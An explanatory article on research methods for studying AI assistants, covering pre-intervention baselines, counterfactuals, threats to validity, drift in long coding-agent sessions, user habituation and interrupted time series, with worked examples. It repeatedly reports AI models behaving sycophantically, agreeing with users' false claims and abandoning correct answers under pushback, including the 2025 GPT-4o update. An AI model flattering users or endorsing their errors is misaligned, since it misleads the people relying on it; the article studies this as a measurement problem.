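# Pre-intervention baselines and before-and-after comparisons in studies of AI assistants

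## What a pre-intervention baseline is and what it is for

A pre-intervention baseline is a record of a behaviour before anyone tries to change it. A clinic testing a depression treatment scores its patients' symptoms before the first session, and a school trying out a reading course tests its pupils before the course begins. Both measure again afterwards and compare the results. Psychology, medicine and economics have relied on baselines for decades, and researchers now use them to study AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out tasks.

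A baseline can consist of many measurements or only one (a one-point baseline). An intervention is any change whose effect someone wants to estimate, such as a new instruction to the assistant, further training, a product update or the removal of access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study that tests explanations of language models' behaviour, uses both terms this way. The researchers measured the baseline rate of a behaviour, edited the prompt (the text the model receives) and checked whether the rate had changed by more than 30 percentage points. They set a threshold because "the behaviour changed" is too vague to check.

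Studies of AI assistants measure the behaviour of the assistant and the behaviour of its users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as a language model's deference to a user's false beliefs, which is easy to count. Fanous and colleagues found that models answering medical and mathematical questions switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which cites that figure, also describes an experiment on users, in which people who had talked with agreeable models came away with more extreme attitudes and were more certain of them. An intervention that changes the assistant may not change its users. For example, a new prompt could halve the rate at which an assistant endorses errors without changing how sure its users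 are of themselves.

### What an assistant's answer depends on

An AI assistant runs on a language model, which its developer replaces or adjusts from time to time. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, defines a model version as a specific release and warns that an update may alter the responses to identical prompts. The product often keeps its name through the update, so someone who uses it in March and again in September may be talking to two different models.

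The company that runs the assistant also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually does not see. The company can change this prompt without retraining the model. The context is everything the model has to work from as it produces its next words, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. The context window is the maximum length of the context, measured in tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols).

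Even with the version and system prompt fixed, a model's behaviour can change as the context fills. Lin notes that by the end of a long session a model may contradict its own earlier answers to identical questions. This is an example of natural progression, the course a behaviour takes when nobody intervenes. The textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* describes a human example from a review by Posternak and Miller, who found that depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% on average before receiving any treatment.

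Researchers also need a way to decide whether an answer counts as sycophantic. Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so they often leave the scoring to a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, which has written instructions on what to count. The judge's own version or prompt can change.

### One pair of figures, four explanations

In this invented example, a company's assistant too often agrees with users' false claims. One week, the staff sample 1,000 conversations in which a user made a false claim, and an LLM judge classifies the assistant as agreeing in 300 of them (30%). The company then adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to correct errors politely. In the next week's sample of 1,000 such conversations, the judge classifies the assistant as agreeing in 200 (20%). Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because the difference between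 two samples of this size has a standard error of about two percentage points. The company announces that its new prompt has cut sycophancy by a third.

It may have. If nothing else was going on, the rate would have stayed at 30% and the prompt took ten points off it.

But suppose the company had spent the month moving its users in batches from an old model version to a newer one that was less likely to agree. The rate had already fallen from 50% to 40% to 30% in successive weeks. It would have fallen another ten points without the prompt, so the prompt had no effect.

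The overall rate may also differ from the baseline because different people were asking. Suppose the assistant agrees with 50% of false claims when users want personal advice and 10% when they want help with schoolwork. If conversations are split evenly between the two, the overall rate is 30%. If exams begin and advice drops to a quarter of the conversations, the overall rate falls to 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, even though the assistant behaves the same way as before in each kind of conversation.

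How often real models give in to a user does depend on how the user disagrees. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions they had shown they could answer, and counted how many answers they gave up when the user stated a wrong opinion. All three gave in more often over several rounds of conversation than after one, so if users began to argue for longer, the measured rate would rise even if the model had not changed. The mix of conversations also shifts in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

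The last possibility is that the scoring changed. The assistant may have agreed in 30% of conversations in both weeks, but the judge's supplier updated the judge in between, and the new version overlooks hedged agreement. If it misses one case of agreement in three, the company records 20%. The way researchers define the rate can also change the result when the assistant's behavior stays the same. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counts an answer as overturned if at least one of the wrong opinions put to the model changes it, so trying more wrong opinions per question could raise the rate but never lower it.

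### The figure that nobody can observe

The company has measured the rate in the second week with the new prompt, but not what the rate would have been that week without it. That missing rate is the counterfactual, and the effect of an intervention is the observed outcome minus the counterfactual. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) gives the standard notation, in which *Y*ᴵ is the outcome with the intervention, *Y*ᴺ is the outcome without it, and the effect at any time after the start is *d* = *Y*ᴵ − *Y*ᴺ. Before the start, the two outcomes are identical because the intervention has not yet happened. A baseline therefore shows the untreated behaviour directly, but only for a period before the one in which the effect is measured.

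A little arithmetic shows what a plain before-and-after comparison takes for granted:

observed change = effect of the intervention + change that would have happened anyway

The change that would have happened without the intervention is the counterfactual minus the baseline. Treating the whole observed change as the effect assumes that this difference is zero. In the invented example, the observed change is a drop of 10 points. If the rate would otherwise have stayed steady, the prompt caused the whole drop. If a decline already under way, a different mix of users or a more lenient judge would have brought the measured rate down to 20% anyway, the prompt had no effect. The observed change is also consistent with any split between these two cases.

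Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the standard one. Holland compared this case with a light switch. Someone who flicks the switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that it would otherwise have stayed dark, and this confidence rests on two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the untreated response is the same no matter when it is measured. Causal transience means that going through the untreated condition and being measured in it does not change how the unit responds later. If the light had been flicking on and off all evening for no apparent reason, temporal stability would be in doubt, and so would the conclusion that the switch turned it on.

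In a laboratory, researchers can keep an assistant nearly unchanged between measurements by fixing its version, system prompt and settings. They can then ask the same question in a fresh conversation, and the earlier conversation has no effect unless the product stores memories of its users. In public use, versions and users both change from week to week. A month with an assistant, or even a questionnaire about loneliness, may also change how a person answers next time.

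Holland stressed that such assumptions are untestable, though careful work can make them plausible. A baseline is therefore evidence about the counterfactual, and researchers need a method to infer the counterfactual from it. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) sorts the methods into forecasts from the treated cases' own past, as in an interrupted time series, and estimates from comparison groups that the intervention did not reach.

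### Level and trend

One earlier measurement gives the level of a behaviour at a single moment, but not its trend, meaning the direction and speed at which it was already changing. In every row of the table below, the invented company records 30% in the last week before the new prompt and 20% in the week after. Only the earlier weeks differ, and the projection extends them in a straight line.

| Three weeks before | Two weeks before | One week before | Projected without the prompt | Observed | Estimated effect |
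|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| 38% | 34% | 30% | 26% | 20% | −6 points |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 20% | none |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 20% | −20 points |

A company that kept only the last week's figure cannot tell which row applies to it. It may even underestimate its prompt's effect, because if sycophancy had been climbing, the true effect is twice the apparent one. The straight-line trend is also an assumption, and sometimes a poor one. A rate that falls from 50% to 30% in two weeks cannot keep falling at that pace for another month, because it would fall below zero.

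Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) illustrates this with a drawing of eight imaginary series, each with four measurements before an intervention and four after. In seven of them, the jump from the fourth measurement to the fifth is the same size. Campbell and Stanley judged the case for an effect to be strong in two of the series and "totally unjustified" in three because of what the other measurements show, such as equally large shifts when nobody had intervened. A significance test on the fourth and fifth measurements alone ignores this evidence. Similarly, the small standard error in the invented example makes sampling chance an unlikely explanation for the change but doesn't show where the rate was heading.

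### The classic threats

Campbell and Stanley were writing for researchers in education. They presented the design with one measurement before and one after as a "bad example", though they thought it worth using where nothing better is possible. Their names for the rival explanations are still in use:

- History: some other event between the two measurements changes the behaviour.
- Maturation: the people under study change simply because time passes, for instance by growing tired or bored.
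- Testing: the first measurement itself alters the result of the second.
- Instrumentation: the measuring tool, or whoever does the scoring, changes between the two measurements.
- Regression: cases that researchers pick for their extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time.
- Dropout ("experimental mortality" in the original): some people leave before the second measurement, and those who stay differ from those who left.

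A change from the baseline can have causes other than the intervention. In a classroom study from 1940, France fell while the students were reading Nazi propaganda, and the news seems a more likely cause of their change in attitude than the reading. People who take an intelligence test for the second time gain as much as three to five IQ points on average without any teaching in between.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for trials that measure how access to AI affects people, gives modern examples of these threats. In one, participants in an eight-week coding study improve through practice alone. In another, a company gives an assistant to its weakest performers and credits it with gains that are partly regression to the mean. The framework also adds a threat that researchers did not face in 1963, model version drift, in which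 a supplier updates the model partway through a trial without announcing it. Lin describes the same event in studies of the models themselves, where the update is another possible explanation for a change that follows the intervention. In a trial of access to AI, the update changes the intervention itself, because early and late participants use different versions of the tool.

The framework's example of instrumentation is an assistant whose interface changes mid-study. This stretches the term, because the interface is part of what participants receive, and Campbell and Stanley meant the thing that does the measuring. Their example was essay grading. If the graders' standards shift between the first batch and the second, the pupils will seem to have improved or declined. The remedy is to shuffle the batches together and hide from the graders which essays came first. The same remedy works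 for an LLM judge, since one fixed version can score both weeks' conversations in random order.

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Comparing Saturday's conversations with Wednesday's would not show how much the prompt change had contributed, because the model was also replaced between those days. There was also little earlier data to compare with. Before the launch OpenAI had run A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model while the rest keep the old one, but none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

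Researchers can sometimes recover a missing baseline for an assistant. If the earlier version is still available, they can put the same false claims to both versions and compare the results, although this will not recreate the conversations that real users were having at the time. They cannot go back to an earlier version of a user, so they have to measure users before the intervention. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to collect and time-stamp baseline data before they assign participants to groups. People who have just learned that they will not get the assistant may answer differently.

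## How behaviour changes when nobody intervenes, and how to record it

Even when nobody intervenes, an assistant's behaviour can change within one working session, and a user's can change within a few weeks. A baseline has to record these changes, but recording an assistant's behaviour can itself alter it.

### Asking a copy of the session

Coding agents are assistants that read files, run commands and edit programs, often for hours. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether these agents drift, meaning that their behaviour changes over a session in a way nobody intended. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat typically answers that it has no personal preferences. After a long coding session, the same model may answer "Python" and praise its instant feedback. Ding and colleagues count this as drift because the style of the answer has changed,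 without assuming that the model has a lasting self.

If researchers tracked drift by interrupting the session every so often to ask the agent about its tastes, each question and answer would become part of the agent's context and affect later measurements. Campbell and Stanley called this threat to validity "testing."

Such an effect can outlast the exchange. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical analysis of people's conversations with chatbots about false beliefs, found that a person's message still influenced the chatbot four messages later. The chatbot's own earlier messages influenced it for longest. The figures may differ for coding sessions, but they suggest that an agent's answer to a test question could disturb the session for longer than the question does.

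Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only in a copy:

1. Cut a recorded session at a chosen point and copy the context up to there.
2. Add the test question to the copy, after a line that asks the agent to set the coding task aside for a moment.
3. Keep the answer and discard the copy. The original session never contains the question.
4. Put the same question to the same model after a filler context, which is meaningless text in the style of "lorem ipsum" with as many characters and turns as the real one.
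5. Let an LLM judge score both answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the manner of an assistant), without knowing which context came before.

The drift gap for a model *M* at position *t* is the difference between the two scores, averaged over the test questions *p*:

Δ(*t*, *M*) = average over *p* of [ *J*(filler, *t*, *p*) − *J*(session, *t*, *p*) ]

*J* is the judge's average score for a question. A positive gap means the real session moved the model away from the assistant's manner. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after real coding work, a gap of 0.83.

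### What the filler controls for

A long context can change a model's answers whatever it contains, so comparing the end of a coding session with a fresh chat would mix the effect of the coding work with the effect of length. In one analysis, Ding and colleagues compared real sessions with an empty context and with a context of meaningless filler text. Scores in the real sessions were 0.68 points lower than with the empty context but only 0.20 points lower than with filler. About 0.48 points of the 0.68-point drop therefore also appeared with filler, and without that baseline, researchers would have attributed the whole drop to the coding.

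Filler cannot show which feature of real work causes the rest of the change in scores. When Ding and colleagues shuffled a session's contents or substituted a different session, scores moved about as much as with the original session. The cause therefore seems to be real working content in general rather than the history of a particular session.

They also asked plain factual questions, such as the product of 7 and 8 or the capital of France. The gap was exactly zero for 21 of the 22 models tested this way, and the remaining model had returned some empty answers. So the drift showed up where a question invited a personal reply, and the models had not simply become worse at answering questions.

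### How large the drift is

Volunteers donated 57 sessions recorded in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Each session has between 28 and 2,484 user messages. To compare models, Ding and colleagues used a single session of 9,643 agent steps, or individual actions by the agent. They tested 23 models from ten organisations with five questions about coding, at 12 positions for all but one model. For 17 of the 23, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after filler. The gaps ran from −0.15, for a model that was slightly more assistant-like after the real session, to 1.00, for the model tested at only one position.

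A Claude model had written the agent's side of that session, so most of the other models were continuing a transcript from a different model. Part of their gap may reflect how readily they pick up another model's style. Nobody has tested how far each of the 23 would drift in a session of its own.

The wider test covered all 57 sessions with one newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and found an average gap of only 0.165. Five judges from different model families produced averages between −0.116 and 0.166, so they disagreed on whether the model had drifted at all. They did agree on which models drift more than others, and Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, showed a positive gap in all 57 sessions. Tests from September 2026 found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, so some newer models still drift.

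A gap near zero can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real session. It had not drifted, but it answered in a personal style both times. Its scores were among the lowest in the group, yet someone who recorded only the gap would count it among the steadiest assistants.

### Drift before the first measurement

The earliest of the 12 positions in the long session was step 100. To see what happened before then, Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight positions from step 1 to step 1,500, with 25 answers per position and context. The table gives the drift gap at six of these eight positions.

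| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

For the three models that drift, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 points either way, so the smaller changes mean little, but the early rise in Sonnet 4.6 is large enough to stand out. A researcher who took a baseline at step 100 and measured again at step 1,500 would find gaps of 0.72 and 0.60 and might conclude that this model is stable, because the drift happened before the baseline. If they instead changed the prompt at step 10 and compared step 5 with step 25, they would wrongly attribute to the new prompt a rise of 0.64 points that happens without it.

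Early measurements also need many answers. In a pilot with five answers per context, Haiku 4.5 already had a gap of 0.60 at step 1. With 25 answers, the measured gap was 0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The same early pattern held across the 57 sessions. Ding and colleagues divided each session into ten equal stretches and found the gap already present at the first checkpoint, with a slight decline afterwards. The agents also did not return to their starting point when they compacted the context, which means replacing older material with a summary to save space. The average change in the gap across 169 compactions was −0.03. A measurement taken just after a compaction therefore cannot replace one from the start of the session.

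### A correction and its placebos

Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the test question. The user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then asks for a one-line command and shows an example. A scripted acknowledgement follows each message.

They compared this exchange with placebo controls, insertions that copy its four-message form but contain nothing about what the model is. One placebo asks for unit conversions. The scores below come from ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.

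| What the researchers inserted | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The corrective exchange | 2.91 |
| Its instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The reminder raised the score by 1.37 points, but the placebos alone raised it by 0.36 to 0.62. Between a quarter and almost half of the gain therefore comes from interrupting the session with something short and orderly, and a study without placebos would have credited all of it to the reminder. On strict formatting tasks, the placebo did about as well as the reminder. Sonnet 5 followed the required format 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% after the reminder (a corrective exchange) and 89.4% after the placebo (unit conversions).

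The remaining gain depends on the reminder's wording, which nearly dictates the answers. The reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the model must then say what kind of code it finds most beautiful. The baselines give another reason to doubt that the exchange restores an earlier state. Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 1.47 after filler to 3.00 after the exchange, but Opus 4.1, which had not drifted, also rose, from 0.93 to 2.77. A better description is that the models followed a recent instruction.

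Even 100 assistant messages after the insertion, however, scores were still close to the maximum. This is good evidence that a few lines inserted into a live session can change the assistant's later behaviour.

### Conversations that settle into an end state

Assistants can also change gradually over a conversation, especially when two of them talk to each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate a controversial topic for 20 turns, one arguing for and the other against, and repeated this for several models and 20 topics. They used an embedding model to turn each response into 384 numbers, which are similar for responses with similar content and style, and then subtracted each topic's average. The debates all began in much the same region of this numerical space. They moved apart over the turns, and each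 model's debates tended to finish in a different region from other models' debates.

Ko and Geiping use a separation score as evidence that different models' debates end in different regions. They divide the average squared distance between one model's endings and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own endings, and treat values above one as a sign of separation. This is a weak test because the average squared distance between two groups always includes the spread within each group, so the score can never fall below one. Two groups that overlapped completely and had equal spread would score two, and four of the eight models score below two. The repeated runs are better evidence, because debates restarted with different random seeds finished in similar regions. Models also still separated when both copies had a neutral role instead of a side to defend.

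In 2025, Anthropic described conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended with the copies exchanging symbols.

Ko and Geiping use the conversations between identical copies of a model as a baseline for mixed pairs. Claude Haiku tends to comment on the debate itself, and its partners began to do the same. GPT-4.1 nano changed more readily under a partner's influence. Without the baseline, nobody could tell which traits a model had picked up from its partner and which it would have shown anyway. An intervention halfway through a conversation also needs a baseline. If someone changes the instructions at turn 10 and measures behaviour at turn 20, the result should be compared with turn 20 of a conversation where the instructions stayed the same.

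### How users' responses fade or grow

Researchers who study new technology have long had to allow for novelty, the extra interest that people show at first and later lose. Habituation is the psychological term for a response that weakens with repetition. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 2,028 British adults who talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each participant to one version for the whole study, so any trend over the sessions came from how people responded to an unchanging assistant.

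After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. A study that stopped after one conversation would have overstated the lasting advantage almost threefold.

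Participants reported their mood before and after each conversation. On average, the warm versions left them 2.5 points more positive than the cold ones, but the warm versions' effect on mood also weakened by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points between the first session and the twentieth. The cold versions showed no significant decline.

The gap in rated helpfulness between warm and cold versions stayed close to zero all month. Sadness at the end of conversations increased by 1.9 points a week across all versions, mainly because it rose in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Researchers therefore cannot apply the trend in one measure to another. If a company replaced its warm assistant with an identical copy after the tenth session and called it an update, ratings of how engaging it was would still fall.

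Users can also write less over time without losing interest. In the 14-day trial described in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used a companion agent about as often in the second week as in the first. Their opening accounts of what was on their minds became 3.4% shorter each day, or more than a third shorter by the last day, yet their average rating of the agent's helpfulness rose from 4.94 to 5.14. Message length alone would have suggested boredom, but people may need fewer words once they know how an agent responds.

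Some questions cannot have a proper baseline because people can answer them only after using the AI. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They measured loneliness on the first day, before participants knew which task they would get, and again on days 7, 14 and 21. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on social health. But participants could not say how humanlike they found Replika until they had used it, so that record starts on day 7, when opinions may already have settled. Kirk and colleagues asked every week whether people saw their AI as a tool or a friend, and found no significant change after the first week.

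### Habits that form in the first few conversations

People's ways of using an assistant can settle even faster. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 139,535 conversations that 7,955 people held with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, so that "please write a poem" and "please fix this code" would be different tasks in the same phrasing. For long-term users, the number of different kinds after *n* conversations closely followed two formulas:

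tasks ≈ 0.645*n* + 0.898

phrasings ≈ 1.004 ln(*n* + 0.768) + 0.450

After five conversations, the average user had tried about four kinds of task and two kinds of phrasing. After twenty, the average user had tried about fourteen kinds of task but only about three and a half kinds of phrasing. By then, users had nearly stopped trying new kinds of phrasing, though they were still trying new kinds of task.

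To check whether users' messages settle into a pattern over time, Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each user's conversations and repeated the analysis. Neighbouring messages became more and more alike in the real order, but hardly did in the shuffled one. The settling therefore reflects change over time rather than the larger number of messages available to compare.

It is less certain whether the first conversations cause the later habits. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for some users being more polite than others. But each user has only one set of first conversations, so the model cannot fully separate habits formed in those conversations from manners the user already had.

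Their data come from WildChat, a public collection that identifies users only by their IP addresses and attracts unusually skilled users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had better records for *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which covers about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The records did not mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers excluded everyone active in the preceding three months and treated the rest as new. They then compared the first quarter of each user's active days with the last. Messages became 6 to 10% more complex, and the share of completed tasks rose by 2% at most. The variety of purposes and subjects fell by 10 to 30%.

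Hicke and Tomlinson found that changes across the whole Copilot population were about three times as large as those within individual users, because people who joined later used the assistant differently from those who joined earlier. A company's average can therefore rise steadily while its individual users barely change. The narrowing of uses may also be specific to Copilot, since WildChat users with low or moderate activity broadened their uses over time.

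Comparing new users with long-standing ones at a single moment makes learning look greater. Anthropic (2026) found in *Learning curves* that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. Among people doing the same kind of task, the difference was about 3 points. Practice may explain this, but as Anthropic points out, the early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got little out of Claude may have left. The Copilot records make a difference in initial skill more plausible, because the heaviest users there stood out from their earliest conversations. To measure learning, researchers have to follow the same people from the beginning, and the first five conversations are the most important to record.

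### Running the same moment twice

Researchers can copy an assistant's session and observe what happens both with and without an intervention, which Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference rules out for people. For example, they can make two copies at step 500, insert the corrective exchange into one and put the same question to both. The model, the files and the preceding conversation are identical, so the untouched copy shows how the assistant would have behaved without the correction. Researchers don't have to assume that the behaviour would have stayed level or continued along a trend. Because a model's answers vary at random, they can draw several from each copy and compare the averages.

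The method works best for the next answer. In a live session, the user would react to the assistant's changed behaviour, and the two versions of the session would soon be about different things. To test whether the corrective exchange still worked 100 messages later, Ding and colleagues replayed the rest of the recorded session after it. The user's messages were therefore replies to the original assistant, and the result leaves out anything the user or the assistant would have done differently.

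Researchers cannot copy a person partway through a study, so Kirk and colleagues could not observe one participant's next ten sessions after the tenth with both a warm and a cold version of the assistant. If they had switched the participant from one version to the other, moods, habits and expectations from the first ten sessions would have carried over.

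## Extending the baseline forward: interrupted time series

When researchers cannot copy what they study to create a comparison group, they can use its past behaviour to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. In an interrupted time series, they measure a behaviour many times at regular intervals, fit a line to the measurements from before the intervention and extend that line past the intervention date. The gap between the extended line and the later measurements is the estimated effect. The method suits product updates, which often reach every user within days and leave nobody on the old version for comparison.

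### The terms of the model

Researchers often use segmented regression, which lets the line jump and change direction at the intervention:

*Y*(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·*t* + *b*₂·*D*(*t*) + *b*₃·(*t* − *t*₀)·*D*(*t*) + error

*Y*(*t*) is the behaviour at time *t*, and the intervention starts at time *t*₀. *D*(*t*) equals 0 before *t*₀ and 1 from then on.

- *b*₀ is the starting level, the height of the line at time zero.
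- *b*₁ is the baseline trend, the change per week (or per day) before the intervention.
- *b*₂ is the jump, the distance between the new line and the old one at the moment of the intervention.
- *b*₃ is the change of slope, the amount by which the weekly change differs from the baseline trend afterwards.
- The error is whatever the two lines leave unexplained.

The counterfactual is *b*₀ + *b*₁·*t*, which extends the pre-intervention line as if the switch had stayed at 0. The estimated effect at any later time *t* is therefore *b*₂ + *b*₃·(*t* − *t*₀).

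Suppose the company with the sycophantic assistant had recorded ten weeks of data before it changed the prompt. The rate of agreement with false claims started at 40% and fell by one point a week. When the company introduced the new prompt in week 10, the rate dropped to 24% and stayed there. The earlier trend would have put the rate at 30% that week, so the jump is −6 points. The slope went from −1 point a week to zero, a change of +1 point a week.

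| Week | Projected without the new prompt | Observed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 24% | −6 points |
| 12 | 28% | 24% | −4 points |
| 14 | 26% | 24% | −2 points |
| 16 | 24% | 24% | none |

The rate was already on course to reach 24% by week 16 without the prompt, so the flat 24% doesn't show a lasting improvement. Comparing it with the average of the ten baseline weeks (35.5%) would credit the prompt with an 11.5-point drop. By week 20, the projected rate is below 24%, which would imply that the prompt is making the assistant worse, but the earlier decline might have levelled off anyway.

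Researchers can fit the whole series at once, as here, or fit only the baseline and forecast the rest. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions* (Stockton, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Fitting the whole series gives steadier estimates, but researchers have to choose the shape of the effect in advance, such as a jump and a new slope. Forecasting doesn't require that choice, which helps when an effect arrives late. In both cases, researchers have to assume that the old pattern would have continued without the intervention.

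### What weakens a projection

Neighbouring measurements tend to resemble each other. If a news story makes users argumentative this week, some of them will still be arguing next week, so both weeks will lie above the line. Ordinary regression treats the two weeks as independent evidence, which makes the estimate look too certain. If each week's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous week's, 26 weeks provide about as much information on the average level as nine independent weeks. Researchers can allow for this by widening the margins of error, commonly with the Newey–West method, or by including earlier values of the series in the model, as Stockton and colleagues do.

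Weekly and yearly cycles cause a different problem. Students use assistants less in the holidays, and office workers use them less at weekends. A few weeks of daily data are enough to model a weekly cycle, but modelling a yearly cycle takes more than one year of data. A baseline from July to December contains no January, so it can't show whether a jump in January is unusual.

The projection also becomes less certain with distance, because a small error in the slope adds up each week. Suppose weekly measurements scatter around a straight trend with independent errors and a standard deviation of one point. With 26 weeks of baseline, the projected line has a standard error of about 0.4 points in the first week after the intervention and 0.9 points in the twenty-first. With only eight weeks of baseline, the standard errors are 0.8 and 3.8 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because these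 calculations assume that the trend is straight and will stay so.

### Visits from ChatGPT to one website

*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) shows how much of an apparent effect can come from the baseline trend. Watanabe and Nakayashiki counted visits to glasp.co from people who had clicked a link in ChatGPT. The count depends on both how often ChatGPT offers links to the site and how often users follow them. Both authors work at Glasp, the company that runs the site, so they were evaluating their employer's project.

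In January 2026 Glasp reworked a large set of pages that summarise YouTube videos as questions and answers, hoping that ChatGPT would send more visitors. It merged duplicate addresses, turned titles into questions and opened pages with short answers that make sense on their own. It also created missing pages that AI companies' crawlers had requested.

ChatGPT was sending more visitors even to the pages that Glasp had not reworked, where visits grew 3.5-fold between January and May. Watanabe and Nakayashiki therefore divided visits to the reworked pages by visits to the rest of the site, which cancels any growth that both share (a difference-in-differences design rests on similar reasoning). They fitted the segmented regression to the logarithm of this ratio, using 26 weeks before the intervention and 21 after. On this scale, the baseline trend can be read as a percentage growth rate and the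 jump as a multiple.

By the last four weeks, the ratio was 4.85 times its baseline average, but it had already been growing by about 2.7% a week before Glasp changed anything. The ratio jumped by an estimated factor of 1.82 in January (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.54), and the slope did not change detectably.

The trend and the jump together roughly reproduce the raw figure. From the middle of the baseline to the middle of the last four weeks is 32 weeks, so:

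1.027³² × 1.82 ≈ 2.35 × 1.82 ≈ 4.3

The small change in slope and week-to-week noise can account for the difference between 4.3 and 4.85. On these estimates, the ratio would have more than doubled even if Glasp had done nothing. Watanabe and Nakayashiki warn against interpreting 4.85 as the effect.

Their monthly figures are another reason to doubt the trend. The table shows each group's visits relative to January 2026, which is set to 100, along with the ratio of the actual visit counts.

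| Month | Reworked pages | Other pages | Ratio of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 46.5 | 227.4 | 0.95 |
| October 2025 | 59.8 | 138.0 | 2.02 |
| December 2025 | 31.3 | 76.5 | 1.91 |
| January 2026 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.67 |
| March 2026 | 273.8 | 177.2 | 7.21 |
| May 2026 | 609.8 | 348.5 | 8.16 |

Between July and December the ratio doubled because the other pages lost two thirds of their visits from ChatGPT, while the pages that Glasp would later rework lost only one third. There is little reason to expect that pattern to continue into 2026, when visits to both groups were growing fast. The ratio was also no higher in December than in October, so steady growth of 2.7% a week describes the baseline poorly. If the ratio had levelled off, the projection is too high and the true jump was larger than 1.82. When Watanabe and Nakayashiki started the baseline in September instead of July,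 they estimated the jump at 2.07.

### Trying dates when nothing happened

The regression gives the January jump a *p*-value of 0.001, so a jump this large would be very rare if nothing had happened in January, provided that the model describes the series correctly. Watanabe and Nakayashiki also ran a placebo test, which depends less on the model. They estimated the jump at each candidate date within the baseline, before Glasp had changed anything, as if the intervention had happened then. A sound method should find jumps near zero at most of these dates.

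January's jump did not stand out from the fake ones. On the logarithmic scale, the fake jumps averaged 0.24, or a rise of 27%. The largest was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the real one. The *p*-value was 0.16, meaning that about one date in six would yield a jump as large as January's even with no intervention. The straight line fits this baseline so badly that the model estimates sudden changes where none is known.

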